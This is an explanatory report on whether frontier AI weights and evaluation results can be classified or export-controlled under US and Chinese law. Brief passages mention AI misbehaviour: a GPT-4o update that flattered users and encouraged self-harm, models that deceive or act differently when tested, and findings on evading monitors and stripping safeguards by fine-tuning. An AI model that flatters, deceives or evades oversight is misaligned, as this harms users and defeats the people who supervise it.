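# Should AI model weights and evaluation results be protected as national security information?

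## What would be protected, and what kinds of legal protection exist?

A small number of companies build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A model that helps a programmer repair software can also help an intruder break into it, so governments have begun to treat these models, and the results of testing them, as matters of national security. The law already lets officials classify information, require a licence to export technology, and prosecute people who leak state secrets. It also lets companies sue over stolen trade secrets. Most of these rules are older than today's AI models. Whether they fit such a model, and whether they should, depends on what needs protecting, which could be a computer file or knowledge of what that file can do.

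### The file

The file holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store everything it has learned. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as the parameters that define how a model behaves.

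Model weights are worth stealing because they cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that class cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), or roughly 750 words. These models and prices are old, but the large gap between training and running costs matters more than the exact figures. A thief with the weights avoids the training cost and needs only the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights, and computers to run the model. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so the computers are a real hurdle for an amateur but much less of one for a state.

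A copy also frees its holder from the developer's controls. Users of a closed model reach it only through the developer's service, where the developer can filter requests, check who is asking, ban an account or withdraw the model. Anyone who holds the weights can switch off external filters, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Safeguards inside the weights last only a little longer, because fine-tuning (further training on a small set of chosen examples) can remove them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo techniques meant to make models resist misuse.

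Protecting a model's weights does not by itself prevent people from using its capabilities. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* distinguishes possession of the weights from access to the outputs, the text or code that a model returns. A foreign engineer who wants help with a guidance system may need only an account to use the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The term is narrower than "open source", which traditionally means that the code, data and methods are public too. Many developers release the weights and keep the rest private. Developers cannot recall weights once they are published, which Casper and colleagues illustrate by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered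 users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could also stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, but every existing copy would still work. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. RAND concluded that once a model is public, guarding any particular copy is pointless.

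Model weights are easier to contain than know-how because they are a discrete object that a company can keep on a few guarded servers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers might protect the techniques behind their models. It found these techniques scattered across code, documents, chat channels and people's heads, with 44 distinct routes by which an adversary might obtain them. An employee can reveal one in conversation. Much of what testers learn about a model is similarly hard to contain, because a finding can be short enough to state in a sentence.

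### The knowledge

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as finding software flaws or troubleshooting virology experiments. A safety finding concerns how the model behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) draws nearly the same line between a system's dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them. An evaluation produces several kinds of material that differ greatly in how much they would help an adversary, though people often discuss publishing or withholding "the evaluation results" as a whole.

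The top level is the **headline score**. It contains no instructions for an attack, but it can help a hostile reader judge which model is worth stealing and which line of attack is worth trying. Biosecurity researchers call this an attention hazard. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, adds that leaked results could steer rival states towards research they would not otherwise have thought promising. But the public also needs to know when AI has crossed a capability threshold. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI models could lift people with little training in biology to expert level or above on computer-based tasks. The study gives aggregate results, omits operational detail, and argues that concealment would leave policymakers unaware of a fast-changing risk. That seems right for most scores, because a government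 that wants companies to take precautions has to be able to explain why.

Outsiders can learn little from a test score without knowing the method. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a virology test of 279 questions, but the evaluation left out the 172 that require images and used only the other 107. A reader who didn't know this could easily compare the score with one from the full test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the grading process and the human performance used for comparison. It cites a published multiple-choice test that OpenAI made open-ended. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can follow such changes only if the company documents them.

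Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, using careful prompts, extra tools or additional training. These "elicitation" techniques work equally well for someone with bad intentions, and experts disagree about how much of them to publish. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, based on discussions at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop frontier models, reports that many experts favoured publication but too few agreed for the Forum to recommend it. The Forum instead suggests sharing an outline of the techniques within trusted networks, and perhaps publishing an estimate of how many hours the testers spent.

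**Test questions** stay private for two reasons. Some are hazardous, because a well-made question about modifying a pathogen shows which modification matters. The other reason, unrelated to security, is that published questions end up in the data on which developers train later models, which spoils the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that when the model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was given one problem from the public programming test HumanEval, it answered the problem and then wrote out the following ones in order. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) lists private question sets and encrypted test data among the remedies. Readers still need some sense of how hard the questions are, so McCaslin and colleagues ask for at least one sample question, with dangerous parts blacked out.

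The **raw outputs** are usually the most dangerous layer in a biological or weapons test, and the least useful to the general public. If a model correctly answers a question about producing a toxin, the transcript is a set of instructions. In a mock example of how to report such an answer, McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the target gene and four protocol steps, but disclose that the missing steps ran to about 600 words. Readers learn how detailed the answer was but not how to carry out the steps. Redaction also prevents outsiders from checking whether the graders were right, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive material to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and printing that body's statement in the public report.

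**Weaknesses in safeguards** become less sensitive over time, at least for closed models. A prompt that reliably defeats a model's refusals is valuable to an attacker until the developer fixes the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum would therefore limit such details to those who need them, then allow wider sharing after a fix or a set period, such as twelve months. Developers of open-weight models cannot make users install a fix, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes, so the flaw may never be fixed. But keeping one flaw in an open-weight model secret protects little, because anyone with the file can remove the safeguards altogether.

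The last category is **findings about behaviour**, such as evidence that a model flatters its users, deceives them, or acts differently when it detects a test. The public usually gains a lot from these findings and an adversary gains little, as the GPT-4o episode suggests. The exceptions are findings detailed enough to serve as a guide, for example to how a model evades its monitors. Thurnherr argues that a rival could also benefit from safety results, because research into making AI systems safer makes them more reliable too.

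How sensitive each layer is depends largely on what the test found. Some experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous capability, so that outsiders can check the claim. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This approach is broadly sensible, but the Forum's members have their own reasons for discretion, and its private tier includes training data and proprietary datasets that they would guard anyway. A rule that sorts information by type of document would also work poorly, because the same table of scores can be harmless for one model and alarming for its successor.

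### Four kinds of protection

**Classification** begins with an official's decision. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets the rules. *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), from ISOO, the office that oversees the classification system, confirms that the order still does so. An authorised official must find that disclosure could be expected to damage national security, and the information must be owned by, produced by or for, or under the control of the government. The expected damage determines whether it is classified as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapons, needs no such decision because it is secret by statute from the moment it exists, or "born secret", as *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) puts it. Classification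 chiefly binds people with security clearances, who can lose their access and their jobs, though the Espionage Act also applies to others and carries up to ten years in prison. The EU institutions have their own security rules for EU classified information.

**State-secrets and data-security law** is the Chinese counterpart, with a wider reach. China's State Secrets Law covers classified information that bears on the country's security and interests. It requires companies and ordinary citizens, as well as officials, to keep this information secret, and people who leak it can face long prison terms. The Data Security Law protects "important data" and "core data", which matter to national security but are not state secrets. Anyone who handles this data must follow rules that mainly cover how they store it and whether they may send it abroad. Violators can be fined or ordered to suspend business.

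**Export control** requires a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign persons. It can apply to privately owned items that no official has marked secret. The rules depend on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, who will receive it and how they will use it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes controls on listed items, controls on named recipients, and "catch-all" rules that can apply even to unlisted items. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as a "deemed export". In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) give the example of an American who shares controlled test prompts with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, which legally counts as an export to Canada. Civil liability is strict, so an honest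 mistake is no defence, and wilful violations carry up to twenty years in prison. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to require licences for two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

**Commercial confidentiality** is the owner's choice. Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It binds employees and partners who have agreed to keep the secret, and anyone who obtains it by improper means. The owner can sue for damages or a court order, and American law punishes theft with up to ten years in prison. The owner remains free to publish the information. In its safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic promises to release key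 information about its evaluations without the sensitive details, and the company decides which details those are.

| Kind of protection | What triggers it | Whom it binds | What breach can cost | Effect of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (US) | An official's decision; for Restricted Data, the subject itself | Mainly cleared persons; criminal law reaches others | Clearance, job, prison | A leak does not end it |
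| State-secrets and data-security law (China) | Classification as a state secret, or status as important or core data | Officials, companies and citizens; anyone handling protected data | Prison for leaks; fines or suspension of business | A leak does not by itself lift the duties |
| Export control (US) | The item, destination, recipient or use | Anyone making the transfer | Civil penalties without fault; prison if wilful | Published information is generally exempt |
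| Commercial confidentiality | Value from secrecy, plus reasonable care | Those who promised silence or used improper means | Damages, court orders, prison for theft | Ends the trade secret |

Classification and state-secrets law restrict who may know a piece of information at all. Export control restricts its transfer. For example, two American engineers in Ohio may discuss a controlled technique with each other, and need a licence only when a foreign colleague joins them. Trade-secret law restricts people who agreed to keep the secret or got it by improper means. The owner may still publish the secret, and a rival who works it out independently may use it.

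Classification and export control differ most clearly in how they treat information that has become public. Under Executive Order 13526, a leak does not automatically declassify anything, so a cleared official may still have to treat a document as secret after it has spread online. The main American export rules, by contrast, generally do not cover information that is public without limits on further distribution, though the separate rules for military technology have a narrower exemption. The main rules can therefore give a company an incentive to publish information, since doing so sometimes removes it from control.

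More than one kind of legal protection can apply to the same record. If an American laboratory tests its model on a dangerous toxin and keeps the transcript confidential, the transcript is probably a trade secret. The exemption for published information does not cover it, and Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such material can count as controlled technology. The laboratory may then need a licence to show the transcript to some of its foreign staff, even though no official has classified it.

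## Can the US government classify a private company's model or test results?

The US government usually can't classify a model or test results if the company paid for the model and ran the tests itself. Classification covers the government's own information, and a frontier model belongs to its developer. Agencies can classify what they learn about the model themselves, and a few statutes and contracts extend secrecy to private work. To go much further, the government would need a new law from Congress that could survive a free-speech challenge.

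### What the classification order requires

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for classification. An authorised official must make the decision, the government must own or control the information, the information must fall into one of eight categories, and the official must expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe that damage. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and weapons of mass destruction.

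For AI companies, the ownership condition matters most. It also appears in the order's definition of "information", so the order doesn't cover a private document that fails this condition, however dangerous the document is. The order doesn't define "control", but its definition of agency records includes papers held by a contractor or grantee if the contract or grant puts them under the agency's control. That suggests control means a legal right over the information itself. A government lawyer could argue that the power to regulate a company is enough, but the government regulates almost every business, so this reading would let it classify almost any company's files.

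The order also bars officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". This protection is narrow because the research must both be basic and lack a clear link to national security. A study of how a neural network represents grammar would qualify. A test of whether a model can help someone modify a pathogen probably wouldn't, even in a university laboratory. Officials also may not classify information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified, though a company can't enforce this rule about doubt in court.

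ISOO issued new appeal procedures under the order in August 2026. Two presidential directives on AI from June 2026 did not change the order's conditions. These are the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also known as Executive Order 14409, and its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced an earlier memorandum on AI in national security.

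### Weights, company tests and government tests

Under the four conditions, the answer differs for a privately trained model, the developer's own evaluation of it, and an intelligence agency's test of it.

| Condition | Privately funded weights | Company's own evaluation | Intelligence agency's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| An authorised official decides | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The government owns, produced, commissioned or controls it | No | No, unless an agency commissioned it | Yes |
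| It fits a listed category | Probably, for a model with dangerous capabilities | Depends on what the test covered | Probably |
| Disclosure would cause damage that an official can describe | Plausible | Depends on the detail | Depends on the detail |
| **Can the government classify it?** | **No** | **Usually not** | **Yes, if the damage is real** |

If a developer trained a model in its own data centre with its investors' money, the government could not classify the weights, even if the model were very good at breaking into computer networks. An official could easily find a category for the weights and describe the damage from a theft, but the government would neither own nor control the file, so it could not be classified.

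NSPM-11 tells agencies to adapt commercial models for national security work. If an agency pays the developer to fine-tune a copy of a model on secret intelligence reports, the government can classify the new weights because the developer produced them for the government, but the original weights remain private.

It is harder to say whether the government can classify a model that a developer has lent it. Under Executive Order 14409, the government invites developers to give it early access to some models, with protection for confidentiality and intellectual property. An agency that keeps a copy on its own servers arguably controls that copy. But it doesn't necessarily control the developer's copy, and classifying only the agency's copy would protect very little because the developer's identical copy would remain unclassified.

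If a developer's own staff write the evaluation questions, run the test and record the answers, the results belong to the company. If the company sends the report to an agency, the agency gets a copy but probably doesn't gain control over the original.

Parts of a company's test results can be classified if they reveal classified government information. Under the White House order, anyone who restates or summarises classified information must carry its markings into the new document. This process, called derivative classification, needs no new decision by a senior official. For example, if an agency lends a developer a classified set of test questions, the parts of the developer's report that reveal those questions are also classified. If the classified portion is small, the order requires writers to put it in a separate addendum where practicable, so the company might still publish the rest.

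Officials can also classify a compilation of harmless facts if the combination reveals something new and damaging. An agency that gathered test results from five companies could perhaps classify the compilation, while each company remained free to publish its own results.

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and the security of government networks, tests the same model on a simulated power grid. The government produced these results, so they meet the ownership condition. The benchmark that the NSA uses to designate "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409 is secret on the same basis. A company has no automatic right to see secret results about its own product.

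The company may still run a similar experiment and publish the same finding, because its own work produced the information. The exception is nuclear weapons design, where independent discovery is no defence. Cleared employees who have read the agency's report may not restate what they read. A prudent company would keep them away from its public evaluations, because otherwise it may struggle to show that a published statement came from its own test.

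A company that thinks an agency has classified too much has a slow remedy. Its cleared staff can challenge the decision inside the agency and then appeal to a panel of senior officials. ISOO reports that this panel has more than 1,200 appeals waiting, over half of them because an agency missed a deadline. AI developers release new models every few months, so a successful appeal could easily come after the classified test result no longer mattered.

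### When secrecy reaches private information

#### Nuclear weapons information

The broadest exception is Restricted Data. Under the Atomic Energy Act, this category covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy (quoted in Mark and Scher, *Governing AI R&D*, 2025). Information belongs to the category regardless of its source and leaves it only when the government declassifies it. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, describe how the government classified an atomic bomb design that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, produced in 1976 from public sources.

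A model could create the same situation as Phillips did. If it answers a question with weapons information that the government still protects, the transcript is Restricted Data as soon as the model writes it. That alone doesn't make the developer a criminal, because prosecutors would have to show that someone communicated the data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or with reason to believe that this would happen. But the Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a violation before it occurs, and the government can subpoena the model's outputs. Zhang and Henderson add that a developer who has publicly warned of nuclear risks from AI would find it hard to deny having had reason to believe that such harm would follow. Unfortunately, this discourages developers from being candid about risk.

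Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights themselves could be "born secret" if users can extract nuclear secrets from them. They think the danger is greatest for open-weight models, whose filters anyone can remove. With a closed model, perhaps only the outputs would count as secret.

No court has tested this theory, and it would be very hard to apply. Researchers can't reliably point to the numbers in a model that hold a particular fact, so the government might have to treat the whole file as secret. The file's status could also depend on whether somebody finds a prompt that reveals the fact. If somebody found one a year after release, thousands of people would unknowingly have Restricted Data on their hard drives. Still, the statute covers "all data" with no exception for software, so a developer can't safely ignore the possibility.

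Zhang and Henderson rate the chance of liability for *outputs* as "high", even when the model has only combined public sources. That seems too confident, since it relies mainly on one trial court's preliminary order from 1979. They argue more convincingly that an uncleared tester often can't tell whether an answer is Restricted Data, because the list of what remains secret is partly secret. A few large developers can sort this out in private conversations with officials, but smaller ones need published guidance and a regular way to get their models checked.

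Restricted Data covers only nuclear matters, so it doesn't include a model that can write a destructive computer virus or help culture a dangerous pathogen.

#### Patent applications

Secrecy orders can also cover private inventions. Mark and Scher trace the idea to a 1917 statute that let the Commissioner of Patents keep certain privately developed patents secret. Under the current law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it. An inventor who deliberately breaks an order can lose the right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. Inventors placed under an order can claim compensation from the government.

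The Invention Secrecy Act has little effect on model weights, because developers normally protect them as trade secrets and don't describe them in patent applications. It matters more for techniques. A company that applies to patent a new training method exposes the method to review and possibly to a secrecy order. A company can avoid both by keeping the method secret or by publishing it and never seeking a patent, so the Act doesn't give the government a general power over AI research.

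#### Contracts and clearances

Companies can agree to secrecy, and this is probably the government's most useful route. The sanctions in the White House order apply to contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees as well as federal staff. If a contractor without classification authority produces something that seems to need protection, it must guard the material and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Employees with clearances sign nondisclosure agreements, some of which require them to submit later writing for review before publication.

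NSPM-11 relies heavily on such consent. It directs agencies to form security partnerships with "willing" companies, offering shared threat intelligence, joint attempts to break models' defences, and help with vetting staff. It also uses contracts for more than secrecy. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no supplier can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

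A developer can refuse contract terms that require secrecy and give up the business. A company with large defence contracts may not feel very free to refuse, but a duty of silence it has agreed to is much harder to challenge in court than one the government has imposed.

### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are government orders that block speech before publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, even though it was properly classified. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Later courts and lawyers often treat these words as the test.

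#### The hydrogen bomb article

The government met that test in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). The journalist Howard Morland had written an article for *The Progressive* magazine on how a hydrogen bomb works, using public sources and interviews with scientists and government employees. The Department of Energy argued that the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together. A federal judge in Wisconsin reluctantly agreed and blocked publication, reasoning that free speech would not survive a nuclear war.

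The case is a weak precedent for keeping AI research secret. The injunction did not keep the information secret. Another newspaper printed a letter containing much of it, the government dropped the case, and no higher court ever ruled on the judge's reasoning. The case still appeals to people who want AI research kept secret, partly because language models are very good at combining scattered facts.

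Mark and Scher, who favour stronger controls on dangerous AI, concede that a law classifying AI research would face the same test. Judges in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but in September 2025 Mark and Scher could point to no comparable demonstration for AI. The government has since set up its classified cyber benchmark, which might give it more specific evidence to show a judge. It would still have to connect a particular publication to a particular disaster, and a high score on a hacking test isn't enough by itself to do that.

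#### Is code speech?

Weights raise a different problem, because it is unclear whether publishing them counts as speech. The closest cases come from the 1990s, when the government required export licences for encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission, and Bernstein sued.

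Rozenshtein (2024) recounts what followed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999 because cryptographers use source code (the form of a program that people write and read) to explain ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. The court declined to decide whether the same was true of object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. It then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before it ruled again. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, although it is famous for establishing that "code is speech".

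*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more legal weight. In that case, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because it is an expressive way to exchange ideas about programming. The court added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. That qualification proved important in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), where a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which an engineer charged with illegally exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor argued that code is speech, but the judge let the charge stand.

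#### The case that weights are functional objects

Rozenshtein argues that weights fall well outside even a generous reading of these cases. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but even a skilled engineer who looked at a model's billions of numbers would understand almost nothing without running the model or analysing it with other software. People share weights mainly so that a computer can carry out a task, so weights are much more like object code than source code.

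Weights also don't count as speech merely because someone could learn something from them. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand somebody the lock. If that made the lock speech, everything would be speech, because every object conveys information about itself.

Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing training algorithms from the weights they produce. The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, because engineers write them in a readable language, discuss them and teach them in universities, but it probably doesn't protect the weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that courts have repeatedly upheld comparable restrictions on source code, which is much more expressive than weights.

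This argument is strong, but less so when applied to people who use models. Rozenshtein accepts that the government couldn't ban a video game merely because its object code isn't speech, and that restrictions on weights might similarly violate the rights of people who use a model to write or find information. He replied in 2024 that most people use closed models or reach models through the cloud, so they don't need the weights. That reply is much weaker now that open-weight models have become much more popular. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers to keep its data private can't simply switch to a cloud service and get the same privacy.

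Other lawyers reject the comparison with object code. Another Lawfare article argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models *of* expression, built from enormous amounts of human writing. If so, restrictions would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, Barthold (2026) expects most current proposals for regulating AI to fail that test, although his main examples concern what chatbots may tell people, such as bans on expert advice. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told the Commerce Department in 2024 that the department might have to tailor any controls on openly released models to the First Amendment (CDT 2024).

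The functional argument seems stronger for the weights themselves. No human can read the file, so it is a poor fit for a doctrine about communication, and its origin in human writing doesn't change how people use it. But the Supreme Court hasn't decided whether software is speech, let alone whether weights are. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Court's rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

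Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections from the start, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible because the protections would add some time and paperwork, while a system without them could be struck down in its first lawsuit if weights are speech, possibly after a dangerous model is already public.

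#### Test results have stronger protection than weights

The padlock argument doesn't help the government stop a company from disclosing its own test results, because an evaluation report is ordinary writing by people for other people. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment protects academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. An order forbidding a developer to publish a finding would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to meet something like the Pentagon Papers test.

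The Constitution probably gives the government more room to restrict model weights than reports about them, and the weights are usually more dangerous. The difficult cases are reports that work as instructions, such as a full transcript on making a nerve agent. A court might well let the government block publication of the instructions but allow the company to announce that its model had produced them.

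### What new legislation would have to add

A president could try to bypass Congress by deleting the ownership condition from Executive Order 13526. That would achieve little, because the order's sanctions apply only to people who work for the government or have a formal tie to it, such as a contract or grant. A developer with no such tie could ignore the classification unless a statute made it binding.

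Congress would therefore have to grant the power clearly. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts expect explicit authority from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find no existing authority to classify private AI research or to restrict frontier models in general. They judge the Defense Production Act, which presidents have used to direct industry in emergencies, to be a risky basis because its purpose is to increase the supply of critical goods. Executive Order 14409 doesn't provide the authority either, since it expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. A separate statute covers export licensing, but licensing exports doesn't make information secret within the US.

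The law would also need a workable definition of what it protects. The Atomic Energy Act can protect "all data" about nuclear weapons because few people outside the weapons programme need it. A statute covering all data about frontier AI would include university courses and much of the software industry. Congress could instead define the protected material by what it enables, such as the weights of models that pass a stated threshold for cyber or biological capability. Such thresholds go out of date quickly, so someone would have to keep revising them.

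For a licensing system, Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts have required when officials decide in advance what people may publish:

- The law sets clear standards for approval and refusal.
- Officials decide promptly.
- The applicant can go to court.
- The government carries the burden of justifying a refusal.

Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to make the rules as neutral as possible about the content of what a model says. Courts apply an easier test to neutral rules, which must be substantially related to an important government interest. But a rule against models that explain how to make bioweapons is plainly about content. For such rules, they rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The government didn't have to prove that an attack was imminent.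 Mark and Scher think this reasoning could support limits on models that help people build biological weapons. They are less confident about the risk that humans lose control of an AI system, which some judges may find too speculative.

Delay would be a serious problem. A major federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review before publication, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to another 90 days in review afterwards. Getting permission to collect standard information from ten or more companies can add more than 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. Some exemption seems necessary, but removing public comment altogether would be a mistake, because that is when outside researchers would point out a badly drawn threshold. Congress could let an agency act at once and require it to take comments within a few months.

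The law would also have to address compensation. Since 1984 the Supreme Court has recognised that trade secrets can be property, which the government may not take without fair compensation. A developer forbidden to sell or release a model that cost a billion dollars to train would certainly seek it. The Invention Secrecy Act already lets inventors claim for the damage that a secrecy order causes, and Congress could copy that approach. The payments would be far larger than for a typical patent, which might discourage officials from ordering secrecy too casually.

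## Do US export controls cover model weights and remote access to a model?

Export controls can apply to technology the government doesn't own, so they avoid the main obstacle to classifying a private company's model. They almost certainly cover the weights of a closed model when someone sends the file abroad. It is much more doubtful that they cover a foreign customer who types in a question and reads the answer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that treated such use as covered, and Anthropic switched off two models worldwide for almost three weeks. The department has since dropped the order, and no US export rule now specifically addresses model weights or the use of a model.

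| Measure | Model weights | Remote use of a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 rule | Closed weights above a training threshold | Not covered | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 |
| June 2026 letter | Two Anthropic models | Any foreign person, anywhere | Lifted on June 30, 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | No new control | Would let Commerce regulate it | Passed the House; still in the Senate in late June 2026 |
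| November 2026 rule | Not covered | Not covered; applies to chips | In force |

### How the regulations work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers commercial products that also have military uses. It sits between the State Department's rules on weapons and the Treasury's sanctions, as Cremean (2025) sets out in *AI Export Controls*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. Under these regulations, a company needs a licence only if all of the following are true:

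- It has an item, meaning a commodity, software or technology that the regulations cover.
- It exports the item, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country.
- Some rule requires a licence for that item, destination, recipient or use.

The best-known rules are in the Commerce Control List, which gives each listed item an export control classification number. An unlisted American item can still need a licence, for example if a foreign military intelligence service will use it. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, telling it in confidence that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter binds only that company, and competitors may never learn of it.

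The Act defines "technology" narrowly, as information, in any form, that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. Mayer Brown points out that the regulations use "required" instead of "necessary". A drawing of a missile part is technology, and so is an engineer's spoken explanation of how to machine it. Weights fit the definition reasonably well because nobody can run the model without them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* accepts that giving someone the weights themselves is probably a release of technology.

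When a company releases technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to releases to US citizens or permanent residents. So if a developer copies its weights to the laptop of a Brazilian engineer who works in San Francisco on a temporary visa, it has probably exported them to Brazil. The developer would need a licence only if a rule restricts sending weights to Brazil.

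The government's best answer to a free-speech challenge is that weights resemble object code, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. A developer could cite that answer to argue that showing weights to a foreign colleague isn't a deemed export. BIS would presumably reply that weights are technology, not software, which is how it classified them in 2025.

The "published exclusion" exempts published information from US export controls, so open-weight models are mostly exempt, whoever downloads them. Posting the weights on an open website is enough to qualify. The exclusion doesn't cover weights that a developer gives to a foreign partner under a confidentiality agreement, and its coverage could be in doubt if a download licence forbids users to share the file. BIS has made exceptions to the exclusion before, for example for computer files that let a machine produce a gun. It could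 try to do the same for weights, but that would invite the free-speech challenge that the exclusion helps it avoid.

A separate exclusion for fundamental research covers technology and software that come out of research in science, engineering or mathematics, if the researchers intend to publish and haven't accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A university group that tests a public model and plans to publish can discuss its results with foreign students. The group can lose this protection if it lets a sponsor decide what it may publish. The exclusion doesn't cover controlled material used in the research. If a company lends the group a closed model's weights, the group may be free to share its findings, but the weights remain subject to the regulations.

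### The January 2025 rule on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first US export control aimed at the weights of frontier models on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The control was part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that mostly dealt with exports of advanced chips. BIS added the weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091.

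The control applied to closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (individual arithmetic steps). *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), from the law firm Wiley, describes a licence requirement for every destination. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 close partners, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, and normally refuse the rest.

A broad exception let companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country receive weights without a licence almost anywhere, apart from Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American developer could therefore store its weights in its own data centre in India, subject to security conditions. An Indian company would have needed a licence for the same weights, and probably wouldn't have got one.

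Under the rule, 4E091 could also cover the weights of a large closed model that a foreign company trained on advanced chips subject to US controls. Fine-tuning or compressing the model did not exempt its weights. US chip controls normally extend to foreign-made items in this way, but this approach had never been applied to model weights.

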